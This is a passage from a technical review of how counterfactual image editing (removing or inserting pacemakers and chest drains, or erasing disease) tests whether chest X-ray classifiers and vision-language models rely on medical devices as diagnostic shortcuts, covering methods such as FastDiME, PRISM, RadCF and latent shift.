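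The AUROC of the fully biased cardiomegaly model fell from 0.98 to 0.58 when pacemakers no longer predicted the disease, so the model relied on pacemakers or on something that accompanies them. Weng and colleagues give the example of printed text markers, whose effect this comparison could not separate from that of the pacemaker itself. The AUROC after flipping is even less informative. Perfect edits would leave the test set balanced, so the AUROC should stay about the same however strongly the model relies on the device.

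The changes in score are better evidence. In both datasets, removing or inserting the device changed the scores of the more strongly biased models more. All three models for each disease scored the same edited images, so damage from the editing alone can't easily explain the differences between the models. A feature associated with the device still could. If images with pacemakers also tended to have monitor leads, the biased models may have learned to use the leads, and FastDiME may have removed some of them along with the pacemaker.

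### Editing noise in the absolute change

In the table, the balanced cardiomegaly model's mean absolute change was 0.12, but its signed changes were only −0.01 and −0.02, so the edits moved individual scores considerably in both directions. Much of the 0.12 is probably noise from the editing, because pacemakers carried no information about the label in this model's training data. This is an inference from the table, and Weng and colleagues do not draw it themselves.

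On this reading, a tester who saw only an absolute change of 0.15 could not tell whether the model was moderately biased or balanced. The absolute change was 0.15 for the moderately biased 75% model and 0.12 for the balanced one, while their removal effects were 0.14 and −0.01.

Some of the 0.12 may be a real response to pacemakers, whose wires might resemble the heart's border in one patient and obscure it in another. The noise also varies with the device, the editor and the model, since the balanced drain model's absolute change was only 0.03.

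This problem also affects the signed change. Weng and colleagues ran the same experiment on photographs of faces, with a smile as the shortcut for predicting age. Removing the smile lowered the balanced model's score by an average of 0.09, although smiling and age were unrelated in its training data. Either the edits systematically altered other signs of age, or the model used features that really change with a smile. A positive removal effect in a single classifier is therefore easier to interpret alongside the result for a comparable model trained on data in which the shortcut does not predict the label.

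### Why removing the drain had so little effect

In the fully biased pneumothorax model, inserting a drain raised the score by an average of 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. The mean absolute change was 0.13, which is also the average of those two figures, so almost all the scores within each half of the test set must have changed in the same direction. Cancellation between increases and decreases therefore can't explain the small removal effect.

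A more likely explanation is that many drains were still partly visible. In a separate check on images that all contained the device, Weng and colleagues found that the edits changed the device classifier's output by an average of about 0.76 for 202 pacemaker images but only about 0.22 for 164 drain images. If a short stretch of drain is enough to raise the pneumothorax score, partial removal would leave the score high and hide the model's reliance on drains.

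Other explanations are possible:

- The drain classifier may have been unsure about the original images. A score that starts at 0.3 can't fall by 0.76, however well the editor removes the drain.
- The pneumothorax scores may have been close to 1, where the sigmoid is nearly flat.
- Some images labelled as having a drain may not have had one. No drain annotations existed for images without disease, so Weng and colleagues trained a network on 3,543 annotated images to infer the missing labels. They kept images with a predicted probability above 0.8 or below 0.01, but the network might still have been confidently wrong.

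A small removal effect is weak evidence against reliance unless the edit removed the whole device. Testers can report the device classifier's score before and after each edit, and ask radiologists to check a sample for leftover pieces. They can also compare removal effects in images where the device was completely removed with those where it wasn't. If the effect is much larger after complete removal, the overall average understates the model's reliance.

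A hospital can use FastDiME to measure these changes in new images without diagnostic labels. But it can't use the numbers in the table as a general scale of bias. A commercial classifier with a removal effect of 0.14 may not have the same bias as the 75% cardiomegaly model, because its design, training data and spread of scores may differ.

### Removing devices with a written prompt

Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) argue in *PRISM* that guiding an edit with a classifier is circular, because the classifier often learns from the same biased data that the edit is supposed to expose. In one of their examples, a classifier-guided editor left the area of a pleural effusion unchanged, but the classifier still classified the edited image as healthy. Their own system, PRISM, uses written instructions instead.

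PRISM adapts Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose image generator, to radiographs. Kumar and colleagues turned the CheXpert labels into captions that list each patient's findings, then trained the denoising network on the images and captions, leaving the parts that encode text and compress images unchanged. To remove a device, the user changes the prompt from one describing a patient with many medical devices to one describing a patient without any.

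The software then adds noise to the compressed image and removes it in fixed, non-random steps, guided by the new prompt. It checks the result by comparing the change in the image with the change in the text:

S = (ΔX · ΔT) / (‖ΔX‖ ‖ΔT‖).

ΔX is the difference between the new and old image features, and ΔT is the difference between the new and old text features. S is the cosine of the angle between ΔX and ΔT. Kumar and colleagues discarded edits with S below 0.1, which is a lenient filter because it accepts angles up to about 84 degrees.

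CheXpert has only one label for all support devices, so the captions don't distinguish drains from pacemakers. A prompt for an image without devices may remove a drain, a central line and monitor leads together. The removal effect would then combine all three and could not be attributed to the drain alone.

PRISM's edits changed the output of a device classifier by an average of 0.845, compared with 0.781 for GANterfactual, an older classifier-guided editor. But Kumar and colleagues used a different classifier for each editor, and GANterfactual worked with smaller images, so the comparison doesn't show which editor removed devices more completely. PRISM's edits stayed closer to the original images, with an average L_1 distance of 0.031, compared with 0.091 for GANterfactual.

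### Devices that a classifier still detects

Kumar and colleagues report that their original classifier, which scored both diseases and devices, still detected support devices after PRISM had removed them. They explain that pleural effusion often accompanies medical devices in CheXpert, so the classifier may have learned to treat effusion as a sign of a device and responded to the fluid that remained. If so, these detections were classifier errors rather than evidence of a failed edit.

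Alternatively, PRISM may have left traces of the device. A faint line or an unusual texture might be enough for a classifier to detect a device even if a person sees none. In that case the classifier was right, and a disease classifier might respond to the same traces. A tester would then underestimate the disease classifier's reliance on devices, as with the partly removed drains.

When Kumar and colleagues added PRISM's images to the training data, the retrained classifier correctly detected no device in the edited image. Both explanations fit this result, because images labelled as device-free could have trained the classifier either not to infer a device from an effusion or to ignore the traces that PRISM leaves behind. A better test would remove devices from radiographs of patients with and without effusion. If the device score stayed high only in patients with effusion, the correlation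 between effusion and devices would be the more likely cause, and if it stayed high in both groups, the traces would be more likely.

It is also unclear how common the problem was. An average change of 0.845 requires a large change in the classifier's output for most images, so persistent detections were either a minority or came from a classifier other than the one used to calculate the average.

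Kumar and colleagues did not measure how much disease scores changed when PRISM removed devices. In their examples, the predicted labels for the other findings stayed the same, which makes very large changes in the scores less likely in those images but does not rule them out.

PRISM has also learned associations between devices and disease. When Kumar and colleagues prompted it to remove cardiomegaly, it also removed the pacemaker but left tubes and monitor stickers in place. In another paper by the group, *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging*, a similar editor did the same on MIMIC-CXR, another public dataset. Neither dataset labels pacemakers separately, so the generators must have learned the association from the images. Removing a pacemaker might also make the heart smaller. Measuring the heart before and after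 the edit would show whether it does.

Some of PRISM's failures were more obvious. It rebuilt the anatomy incorrectly where several tubes overlapped, and in one patient, removing the devices made the chest look more female. Jabbour and colleagues found that skewing training data by sex made a heart failure classifier less accurate, so a change in apparent sex could alter a score even if the classifier ignored devices.

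### Abduction, action and prediction

Prompted editors have no explicit account of what should stay the same. A structural causal model provides one by treating the radiograph as the output of a function,

x = f(pa, u),

where pa, the parents, are named causes such as age and the presence of a device, and u stands for everything else that makes this patient's image unique. Generating a counterfactual then takes three operations. Abduction works out u from the image and its known parents. Action changes one parent, for example from "device" to "no device". Prediction runs the function again with the new parent and the same u.

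Suppose a pixel's brightness is 0.2 + 0.5d + u, where d is 1 if a drain crosses the pixel and 0 if not, and u is particular to the patient. If a pixel under a drain has a brightness of 0.76, abduction gives u = 0.06. Setting d to 0 and keeping u gives a brightness of 0.26 without the drain. Replacing the pixel with the average drain-free value of 0.2 would lose the patient's 0.06.

Any error in the function carries over to the edited image. If the drain in this image added 0.4 rather than 0.5, the correct brightness without it would be 0.36. The edit would make the pixel 0.10 too dark and leave a faint dark line where the drain had been.

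Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), of the drug company GSK and Imperial College London, apply this approach to whole radiographs in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*. Their system, RadCF, first compresses the image into a smaller set of numbers, z₀. A network v then describes how to move gradually between z₀ and random noise, given the parents:

u = z₀ + ∫₀¹ v(z_t, t, pa) dt

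z̃₀ = u − ∫₀¹ v(z_t, t, p̃a) dt.

The first line is abduction, which uses the patient's actual parents, and the second is prediction, which uses the altered parents p̃a. Software approximates each integral in 200 steps and turns z̃₀ back into an image. If the parents don't change, the second line should undo the first.

Xing and colleagues pretrained RadCF on CheXpert, then adapted it to BRAX, a Brazilian collection. The parents for BRAX were the direction of the X-ray beam, sex, age, effusion and the presence of a device. Because the BRAX device labels were so noisy, Xing and colleagues excluded images on which a separate device classifier's confidence was below 0.85. This reduced the collection from 19,309 frontal images to 14,636, and may have removed many of the devices that are hardest to see.

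### How well RadCF changes the device

RadCF's device edits reached a target accuracy of 0.729, meaning that another classifier agreed with the intended device status in 72.9% of the edited images. Xing and colleagues show examples of devices being removed, but this accuracy appears to cover both removals and insertions across all 3,000 test images. Only about 38% of BRAX images contain a device, so most of these edits would have been insertions. The accuracy for removals alone could be higher or lower.

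Some of the remaining 27% may have been successful edits, because the classifier that checked them was unreliable. Its AUROC for detecting devices was 0.939 in images taken from front to back, usually of patients in bed, but only 0.743 in images taken from back to front, which made up about 70% of the collection. When Xing and colleagues changed only effusion, sex or age, the classifier's output matched the original device label in 73% to 79% of images.

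As a rough example, suppose the checker classifies 78.6% of images correctly, the highest of those figures, and RadCF succeeds in 90% of edits. The expected target accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.786 + 0.1 × 0.214, or about 0.729. The true success rate could therefore be much higher than the reported figure. It could also be lower, if RadCF produces patterns that the checker wrongly classifies as a device or its absence.

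Xing and colleagues tested how much the apparent success of effusion edits depends on the classifier used to check them. Six public classifiers scored the same edited images, and the apparent success rate ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%. The classifiers ranked the editing methods in nearly the same order, so they may be more reliable for comparing methods than for estimating how often one succeeds. There was no such comparison for devices.

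Abduction was also incomplete. Ideally, u contains no information about the parents, because the model receives them separately. In one version of RadCF, a simple classifier could predict the beam direction from u with an AUROC of 0.967. If u similarly retains information about a drain, the prediction step may redraw part of the drain even with the device label set to "no".

The causal model can also omit important parents. The five used for BRAX did not include pneumothorax. If drains and pneumothorax occur together in the data, RadCF may learn both as part of a device's appearance and remove the air along with the drain. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that images and labels alone can't show whether such unmeasured causes exist.

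### A shortcut test that changed the view

Xing and colleagues also used RadCF to test classifiers for shortcuts, but in this experiment they changed the view instead of the device. The view is the direction of the X-ray beam, either front to back or back to front. They trained effusion classifiers on NIH images at ten levels of bias, which set how strongly the view predicted effusion, and then generated a version of each test image in the other view.

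The share of predictions that flipped rose from 11% without the added bias to 47% at the highest level of bias. Ordinary changes such as mirroring the image or adjusting its brightness did not produce this rise, so it was not due to a general increase in sensitivity to image changes. The classifiers' AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. This kind of counterfactual can therefore expose reliance on the view, but the experiment did not measure reliance on drains or pacemakers, which are much smaller and harder to edit separately.

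Xing and colleagues also trained classifiers on generated images to make them rely less on the view, and tested them with images from a different version of RadCF. If the same version had generated both sets, a classifier could have appeared robust because it had learned to recognise the generator's traces. Separating the training and test generators in this way would be useful in a device test. Kumar and colleagues did not do this when they showed that their retrained classifier accepted PRISM's edits.

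### Vision-language models

The studies above edited images to test ordinary classifiers, but systems that answer questions about a radiograph or write a report may also rely on devices. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a model that wrongly reported a pneumothorax and, when asked for its evidence, cited a chest drain. This is a reason to suspect that the drain led to the error, but the model's explanation may not match how it produced the answer. Removing the drain from the image and asking the model again would test this directly.

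No study published in 2026 appears to have run this test on a vision-language model. The closest study edited findings instead of devices. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used inpainting to erase lesions from several kinds of medical image, including chest radiographs. They also made a control edit of the same shape elsewhere in each image, and asked the models whether the finding was present.

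Nine commercial models answered correctly on 83% to 89% of the original images with lesions, but still reported the finding on 41% to 62% of the versions with the lesions erased. Some erasures were incomplete, and specialists accepted only 20 of the 36 they assessed. On those 20, the models still reported the finding 43% of the time.

The main measure was the share of erased images that a model called free of the finding or referred for review, minus the corresponding share of control-edited images. Scores were between 0.27 and 0.47. A model scores zero if it always gives the same answer or if it answers "absent" whenever it detects an edit.

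The same design could test reliance on drains. Erasing a lesion should change the model's answer, but erasing a drain should not if the pneumothorax is still visible. Suppose a model switches from "pneumothorax" to "no pneumothorax" in 30% of images after the drain is erased and in 8% after a control edit. The difference of 22 percentage points would suggest that the model relies on drains, provided the edits left the pneumothorax visible.

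If a vision-language model gave the same answer with and without the device, the result would be harder to interpret than for a classifier, because the model may not be using the image at all. Lotfinia and colleagues found that four of the eight systems in their full audit used the radiograph but kept about half of their correct answers when given another patient's image with the opposite label. A model given only the question text was right 55.3% of the time, more often than two of the systems that also received the image. Before concluding that such a system ignores drains, a tester should check that its answers about pneumothorax depend on the radiograph.

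## Inserting a device into a radiograph without one

Removing a drain from a radiograph tests whether the drain is necessary for a high pneumothorax score, that is, whether the score falls without it. A drain is sufficient if adding it to a radiograph of a healthy chest, with no pneumothorax, produces a high score.

### Necessary and sufficient cues

Suppose that one model reports pneumothorax if it detects either a drain or a pleural line, and another reports it only if it detects both:

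| Image | Either-cue model | Both-cue model |
|---|---|---|
| Drain and pleural line | pneumothorax | pneumothorax |
| Pleural line only | pneumothorax | no pneumothorax |
| Drain only | pneumothorax | no pneumothorax |
| Neither | no pneumothorax | no pneumothorax |

Inserting a drain into a healthy image changes the either-cue model's answer to "pneumothorax". Removing the drain from an image with both cues does not change its answer, because the pleural line is still there, so a tester who only removed drains would wrongly conclude that the model ignores them. The both-cue model's answer changes when the drain is removed from the diseased image, but not when a drain is inserted into the healthy one.

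The results differ because the disease is present in one image and absent in the other, not because one edit inserts the drain and the other removes it. If a patient's lung has re-expanded but the drain is still in place, removing the drain also changes the either-cue model's answer. Testers should therefore report removal effects separately for images with and without the disease. Insertion is useful because healthy radiographs without devices are plentiful, while radiographs with a drain and no pneumothorax are scarce. If the biased pneumothorax model in the FastDiME experiment by Weng and colleagues responds to either cue, that might partly explain why inserting drains changed its scores more than removing them.

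Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, formally define sufficient and necessary sets of pixels. A sufficient set is a smallest set that still produces the original class when all other pixels are masked. A necessary set is a smallest set that changes the class when masked. The definitions allow the mask to be another image, which comes close to pasting a device onto another patient's radiograph.

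They also show that sufficiency depends on the surroundings. A small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybug was enough for a ResNet-50 network to classify the image as a ladybug. Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the classification to a kind of newt, although the network classified the whole photograph as a ladybug. A drain might likewise be sufficient on one healthy chest but not on another, so testers need many starting images.

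### Pasting a device from another radiograph

The most direct method is to outline a device in a donor radiograph, cut it out, rescale it and blend it into the recipient image. A pacemaker generator suits this method because it blocks most X-rays, so its pixels contain little of the donor's anatomy. The wires are harder to transfer because they have to follow the recipient's veins and end inside the heart.

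The pixels that show a plastic drain also show the donor's ribs and lung. If the tester cuts out a margin around the drain, the pasted patch may include the donor's pleural line, a sign of pneumothorax that could itself raise the pneumothorax score. Using donors who had a drain for fluid and no pneumothorax avoids this problem. Testers can also paste a strip of the same shape from a device-free part of the donor image. If that strip also raises the score, the model may be responding to the seam or to differences in sharpness and noise.

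### Why a tube multiplies the transmitted X-rays

Drawing the device avoids the donor's anatomy, but the drawing has to follow the physics of the image. A thin layer of material with thickness dl stops or scatters a fixed fraction, μ dl, of the X-rays that reach it:

dI = −μ I dl.

Adding up all the layers between the X-ray source and the detector gives

I = I₀ exp(−∫ μ dl),

where I₀ is the intensity of the beam before it enters the patient. If a device adds an amount a to the integral, the detector receives

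I′ = I₀ exp(−∫ μ dl − a) = I exp(−a).

The device therefore multiplies the transmitted intensity by a constant factor. Suppose a tube has a = 0.2, so it lets through exp(−0.2), or about 82%, of the X-rays. Without the tube, the detector receives 1,000 units behind the lung and 200 behind the heart.

| Location | Without tube | With tube | Reduction | After subtracting 181 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
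| Lung | 1,000 | 819 | 181 | 819 |
| Heart | 200 | 164 | 36 | 19 |

Subtracting the same 181 units everywhere is correct over the lung but leaves only 19 units over the heart. The plastic tube would look like metal there, because a real object would need an attenuation of ln(200/19), or about 2.35, to reduce 200 units to 19, which is nearly twelve times the tube's attenuation.

For most radiographs shown on a screen, the software takes the logarithm of the raw intensity and reverses the scale so that dense material looks pale. Since ln I′ = ln I − a, the tube changes a purely logarithmic image by the same amount everywhere. With 60 grey levels per unit of attenuation, it adds 12 levels over both the lung and the heart, so adding a fixed grey value would be right in such an image.

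This rule doesn't hold after contrast processing, because manufacturers apply curves that stretch some shades and compress others. If the curve has a slope of 1.5 at the shade of the lung and 0.5 at the paler shade of the heart, the same tube adds 18 levels over the lung and 6 over the heart. Adding 12 levels along the whole tube in the finished image would make it too faint over the lung and too bright over the heart. Some software also adjusts each region according to the range of shades in it, so a real tube slightly changes the appearance of the tissue beside it. Scattered X-rays weaken contrast further, especially behind dense tissue.

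A hospital with access to the raw detector data can multiply the intensities and then run its usual processing. Testers who have only processed images can measure how strongly real tubes stand out over the lung and heart in the same collection, and make the inserted tube stand out equally.

### Drawing a simulated tube

Most research on simulated tubes comes from attempts to find misplaced real ones. Yi, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Computer-Aided Assessment of Catheters and Tubes on Radiographs*, review this work and call the shortage of annotated images a major obstacle. They also note that catheters can have low contrast and that the heart's shadow can obscure feeding tubes. A simulated tube that is equally bright along its length would therefore be easier to detect than many real ones.

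The review includes an early solution to the annotation problem. Yi, Babyn and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic catheter detection in pediatric X-ray images using a scale-recurrent network*, simulated tubes in four steps:

1. Define a cross-section, with a hollow plastic tube and a strip of denser material that shows up on X-rays.
2. Calculate how much of the beam the cross-section blocks at each point across its width, with the tube rotated by 0, 30, 60 or 90 degrees.
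3. Use the result as a brush and draw along a smooth random curve.
4. Add the drawing to a real radiograph with a random weight between 0.15 and 0.35.

For the larger tubes, they set the outer diameter to 160 units and the inner diameter to 80, with an attenuation of 0.1 per unit for the plastic and 1 per unit for the strip. A ray through the middle of the tube crosses 80 units of plastic, while a ray just touching the inner wall crosses about 139. The tube therefore has two pale edges and a darker centre, unlike a plain pale line. Where a ray through the middle also crosses the full 30-unit thickness of the strip, the total attenuation rises from 8 to 35, so the strip can dominate the tube's appearance.

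They drew tubes on 2,515 adult radiographs, trained a network to mark them, and tested it on radiographs of newborns. It sometimes marked the edge of the rib cage or an unidentified line as a catheter. Printed letters also caused errors in early experiments, so they pasted letters into the training images and trained the network to label text as a separate class.

Placement matters as well as appearance. In *Endotracheal Tube Detection and Segmentation in Chest Radiographs using Synthetic Data*, Frid-Adar, Amer and Greenspan (2019) used a network to outline the collarbones and drew breathing tubes down the windpipe between them. The tubes started at the top of the image and ended up to 30 pixels below the lowest point of the collarbones. The group used only images taken from front to back, the usual direction for patients in bed, because a patient with a breathing tube would not normally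 be standing. Beam direction also affects how devices look, so Xing and colleagues trained a separate device classifier for each direction.

Frid-Adar and colleagues trained a network on 869 images with simulated tubes and 800 without, and it detected breathing tubes in real radiographs with an AUROC of 0.96. They then used it to find thousands of real examples, and further training on those raised the AUROC to 0.99. So a network can learn to recognise real tubes from simulated ones. In an insertion test, a diagnostic model that learned from real tubes has to recognise a simulated one instead.

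### How realistic the tube has to be

Sirazitdinov, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *Tubular Shape Aware Data Generation for Semantic Segmentation in Medical Imaging*, compared three ways of making tubes. The simplest was to blur a tube-shaped mask and add it to the radiograph. The next was to draw edges and a centreline, distort them slightly and adapt them to the local brightness. The most elaborate used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. The edited image was

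x′ = x + m · G(x, m),

where m is the tube's mask and G is the generator's output. The mask confines the change to the tube. A further penalty used a filter that responds to tubes, where brightness changes sharply across the object but hardly at all along it.

They trained networks to outline tubes, using each kind of simulated image, and tested them on real radiographs. The Dice scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, varied with the loss function used in training:

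| Tubes in the training images | Dice score on real tubes |
|---|---|
| Blurred masks | 6 to 11 |
| Drawn edges and centrelines | 42 to 52 |
| GAN | 46 to 54 |
| Real, annotated by hand | 64 to 70 |

The blurred masks apparently lacked most of the features that a network uses to detect a real tube. A pneumothorax classifier that relies on drains might not respond to a blurred mask, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it doesn't rely on them. Before interpreting a small insertion effect, testers should check that a detector trained only on real devices detects the inserted one. Even the GAN's tubes had pixelated borders and altered centrelines, which could raise or lower a score.

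All three groups used simulated tubes to train networks that detect or outline devices. None inserted the tubes into healthy radiographs to see whether a diagnostic model's output changed, although their methods would suit that test.

### Generating a device

Diffusion models can add a device with realistic shading from a prompt or label, but they may add disease along with it. PRISM removed pacemakers along with enlarged hearts, but when Kumar and colleagues prompted it to remove a pleural effusion from an image that also showed an enlarged heart, it left the pacemaker in place. It had apparently linked pacemakers to enlarged hearts in particular, so it might also enlarge the heart when asked to add a pacemaker. A heart failure score could then rise legitimately, because the heart is larger. Measuring the heart would reveal this, as with removal, and a generator that can change only the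 device's pixels would prevent it.

*RadEdit*, the diffusion-based editor described earlier, provides the clearest published result for an inserted pacemaker, but the model under test outlined the lungs and did not diagnose disease. The researchers added pacemakers to mostly healthy radiographs and compared each model's outline with the original, hand-drawn one. They restricted the prompt's influence to the lung area, which the generator often overlaps on a radiograph. One model had learned from a small set of mostly healthy patients, and the other, more robust one from a larger set with many abnormalities. *RadEdit* reports these Dice scores:

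| Test images | Model trained on mostly healthy patients | More robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 95.5 |
| Pacemaker added | 85.0 | 87.3 |
| Consolidation added | 85.9 | 88.1 |
| Oedema added | 93.8 | 93.9 |

In an example image, the first model left the area covered by the pacemaker out of its lung outline. The drop in its Dice score from 97.4 to 85.0 suggests further errors. If the model's only mistake were to leave out parts of the lung, its outline would have covered 95% of the lung before the edit and 74% after, and a pacemaker generator is unlikely to hide a fifth of the lungs. The model may have missed nearby lung as well, or the editor may have moved the lung's border, which would make the original outline wrong for the new image. The researchers acknowledge that poor edits can lower a model's performance.

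Both models processed the same edited images, so moved borders alone can't easily explain why the first model lost 12.4 points and the more robust one lost 8.2. Differences in training probably explain some of the gap.

The result shows that a pacemaker can disturb segmentation, but not that either model used it for diagnosis, because both models only outlined the lungs and gave no score for heart disease. They also need not have recognised the pacemaker. Consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces and turns part of the lung white, lowered the segmentation scores by almost as much, so both models may simply have excluded pale areas from the lung. To test diagnostic use, the researchers would have had to run a heart failure classifier on the same images before and after inserting the pacemaker and compare its scores.

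### Comparison objects

An inserted device also adds a pale shape to the image, and a model may respond to that shape rather than to features specific to the device. Testers can check for this by using the same software to insert other objects of similar size and contrast. In the table, "similar response" means that the object changes the logit about as much as the device does.

| Comparison object | What a similar response suggests | What a much weaker response suggests |
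|---|---|---|
| Plain pale line along a random curve | Any line of this kind is enough | The drain's structure or path matters |
| Dense disc the size of a pacemaker generator | A dense, rounded shape is enough | The generator's details, its wires or its position matter |
| Realistic device in an impossible position | The device's appearance is enough, wherever it is | The model also uses position, or fails to recognise the device there |

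A model that responds to the random curve may still have learned to associate drains with pneumothorax. The network that Yi and colleagues trained in 2018 marked ribs and heart-monitor leads along with catheters at its coarsest scale, because they all look alike in a small image. A pneumothorax classifier that works at low resolution may also treat any pale line as a drain, or it may mistake the curve for a pleural line. A second classifier, trained on data in which drains and pneumothorax are unrelated, would help separate these explanations. If it also responds to the curve, resemblance to the pleural line is the more likely explanation.

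The disc is most useful when a model might mistake a pacemaker for a tumour, as in the radiograph Khanal and colleagues describe, where the generator lay over the upper left lung. If a plain disc in the same place raises the lung mass score as much as the pacemaker does, the shape is enough to explain the error. For a heart failure score, testers can insert the parts separately. If a complete pacemaker raised the logit by 1.5, the disc by 0.2 and the wires alone by 1.2, the model would be responding mainly to the wires, either because it recognises them or because they alter the apparent outline of the heart.

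*DeCoDEx* (2024) put a black dot with a radius of 9 pixels in the centre of chest radiographs to study how image editors handle misleading correlations. Its classifier learned from images containing the dot. An insertion test could also use a disc, but the disc should be new to the model, so that any response comes from its resemblance to something in the training data. It should also be pale, because a black disc looks more like air than metal.

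It is hard to choose a position that a real device could not occupy. The 2020 review by Yi and colleagues cites an estimate that 30% of chest drains are malpositioned, and lists the heart and great vessels among the places where they can end up. Tubing on the skin can also appear almost anywhere, because a radiograph flattens the body into two dimensions. A drain that enters the image at the neck and runs straight down the spine is a better choice than one a few centimetres from its usual place. If the model does not respond to it, testers should move the same drawing to a normal position on the same chest. A response there would show that the model can detect the drawing and that its location affects the model's output.

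## Removing the disease while leaving the device in place

Testers can also erase the pneumothorax and keep the drain. This produces a disease counterfactual, ideally the same radiograph with only the disease removed. If a classifier still predicts pneumothorax, something else is keeping its score high, most likely the drain.

Images that show a device without the disease also occur in hospitals. After doctors drain a pneumothorax, the lung re-expands while the chest tube is still in place. A classifier that responds to the tube would keep predicting pneumothorax after it has resolved.

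Erasing the pneumothorax lets testers report accuracy because the right answer is then "no pneumothorax", whereas they don't know in advance how much erasing a drain should change the score. But a model can pass the pneumothorax-erasure test and still use drains. Suppose a classifier's logit is −0.5, plus 1.5 for a pleural line and 1.0 for a drain. In an image with both, erasing the pneumothorax lowers the logit from 2.0 to 0.5, a score of 0.62, so the model still predicts pneumothorax and fails. If the drain added only 0.3, the logit would fall to −0.2, a score of 0.45, and the model would pass. The both-cue model from the previous section would also pass, although it would miss every pneumothorax patient without a drain.

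### Changing the image until the diagnosis changes

Some methods that can remove disease from a radiograph were designed to explain a classifier's decisions. They alter the image until the classifier's score reaches a target, and the user looks at what changed. Because the score changes by design, only the altered image can provide evidence about whether the classifier uses the device.

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, use an autoencoder. Its encoder E compresses the image into a list of numbers, z = E(x), and its decoder D turns such a list back into an image. For a classifier f, they compute

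z_λ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z

x′_λ = D(z_λ).

A negative λ lowers the score. The software decreases λ in steps of 10, with a target of a 30% fall in the score, and joins the resulting images into a short video. Adjusting the pixels directly along the classifier's gradient could lower the score through changes too faint to see. The decoder limits this because it tends to produce images like those it was trained on.

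Two public classifiers tested by Cohen and colleagues detected pneumothorax with AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.67, but the areas highlighted by latent shift and by three gradient methods barely overlapped experts' outlines of the pneumothorax (intersection over union of 0.01 to 0.03). Two radiologists reviewed 240 positive predictions for six findings, half of which were false. One wrote afterwards that the model "sometimes predicts pneumothorax just because there is a chest tube", which was an impression from viewing both the videos and the gradient maps rather than a count. Cohen and colleagues suggest that images 224 pixels wide may be too coarse to show the small features at the edge of the lung.

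*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a shorter account of the same reader study, adds that the classifier confused a port (a small chamber under the skin through which doctors give drugs) with a mass. The video showed this by shrinking the port as the mass score fell. The port may simply look like a mass, but the classifier may also have learned that ports accompany tumours, since many deliver chemotherapy. The videos raised the radiologists' confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 on a five-point scale, but didn't make them significantly less confident in false ones.

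### Why a vanishing drain is only a hint

If a drain fades as the pneumothorax score falls, the classifier may have been using it. The generator may also have removed it by association. Suppose the autoencoder learned from images in which drains and pneumothorax occur together, and one number, z₁, controls both the amount of air, a = 2z₁, and the brightness of the drain, d = z₁. For a classifier that responds only to air,

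∂f/∂z₁ = 2 · ∂f/∂a,

which is not zero. Latent shift therefore lowers z₁, and the drain fades along with the air even though the classifier ignores drains.

The opposite error can also occur. Cohen and colleagues found that an autoencoder that compressed images too strongly lost small features such as ribs. If it also lost a thin drain, the drain would be missing from the first frame, and the video could not show it fading. Compression alone can also change the score. Passing images with pneumothorax through the autoencoder without any shift lowered one classifier's average score from 0.49 to 0.43.

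Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, make a general objection to using one opaque model to explain another. A user can't easily tell whether the edited image reflects the classifier's behaviour or the generator's idea of a plausible image. Their method uses no generator:

1. Find the image most similar to the original among those that the classifier labels as diseased.
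2. Take the smallest set of its pixels that is enough to produce that label.
3. Shift a small rectangle of the original towards those pixel values until the label changes.
4. If it doesn't change, try a larger rectangle.

The method was tested on brain scans and photographs of skin lesions. It turns "healthy" predictions into "diseased" ones, so in this form it can't erase a pneumothorax. However, a tester can confine the changes to a chosen region, and so could check whether changes outside the lungs are enough to produce a pneumothorax label, although the altered patch may not look like a real object.

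### Progressive exaggeration

Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, train a generator to produce a version of the radiograph for any score the user requests. An encoder E compresses the image, and a generator G redraws it for a target score c:

x_c = G(E(x), c).

Raising the target score c from 0 to 1 in ten steps produces a series of images in which, for example, the heart gradually grows. During training, a second network pushes the generator towards realistic images, and a penalty keeps the classifier's score on the edited image x_c close to c. The group built generators for cardiomegaly, pleural effusion and oedema, but not for pneumothorax. The score moved by more than 0.8 in 91% to 98% of the edited images.

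Generators of this kind can drop small or unusual details, including pacemakers. Singla and colleagues therefore added a loss that compares the original x with a reconstruction x′:

L_rec(x, x′) = Σ_j (mean of |x − x′| over region j) + KL(O(x) ‖ O(x′)).

The first term averages the difference separately over each anatomical region, so a small region counts as much as a large one. In the second term, O is the probability a detector gives for a device being present in each box where it found one in the original image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

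The loss applies to two reconstructions, one made by requesting the score the image already has and the other by changing the diagnosis and then changing it back. It never applies to the changed image, which therefore needs to retain only enough information for the generator to restore the pacemaker when it reverses the change. A faint trace might be enough. In an earlier version of the paper, Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2021) explain that they left the changed image out of the loss to avoid biasing the explanation towards foreign objects.

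The results are consistent with this weakness. Among images in which the detector had found a pacemaker, it found one again in 52% of the changed versions, compared with 40% when the group used a plain pixel loss. For other hardware, the figures were 63% and 32%. The detector was only 80% accurate, so it may have missed some surviving devices. If it recognised 80% of surviving pacemakers and made no false detections, the true survival rate would be 65% (0.52/0.8). Either way, many pacemakers disappeared, and we can't tell from this whether the cardiomegaly classifier used them.

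### Holding the device in place with a detector

*DeCoDEx* (2024) describes a diffusion editor that uses a device detector during the edit itself. Like FastDiME, it removes noise step by step and follows a gradient. FastDiME follows a device classifier to change the device, whereas *DeCoDEx* follows the diagnostic classifier to change the disease and uses the detector to resist changes to the device:

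L = λ_c L_class + λ_d L_det + λ_p L_perc.

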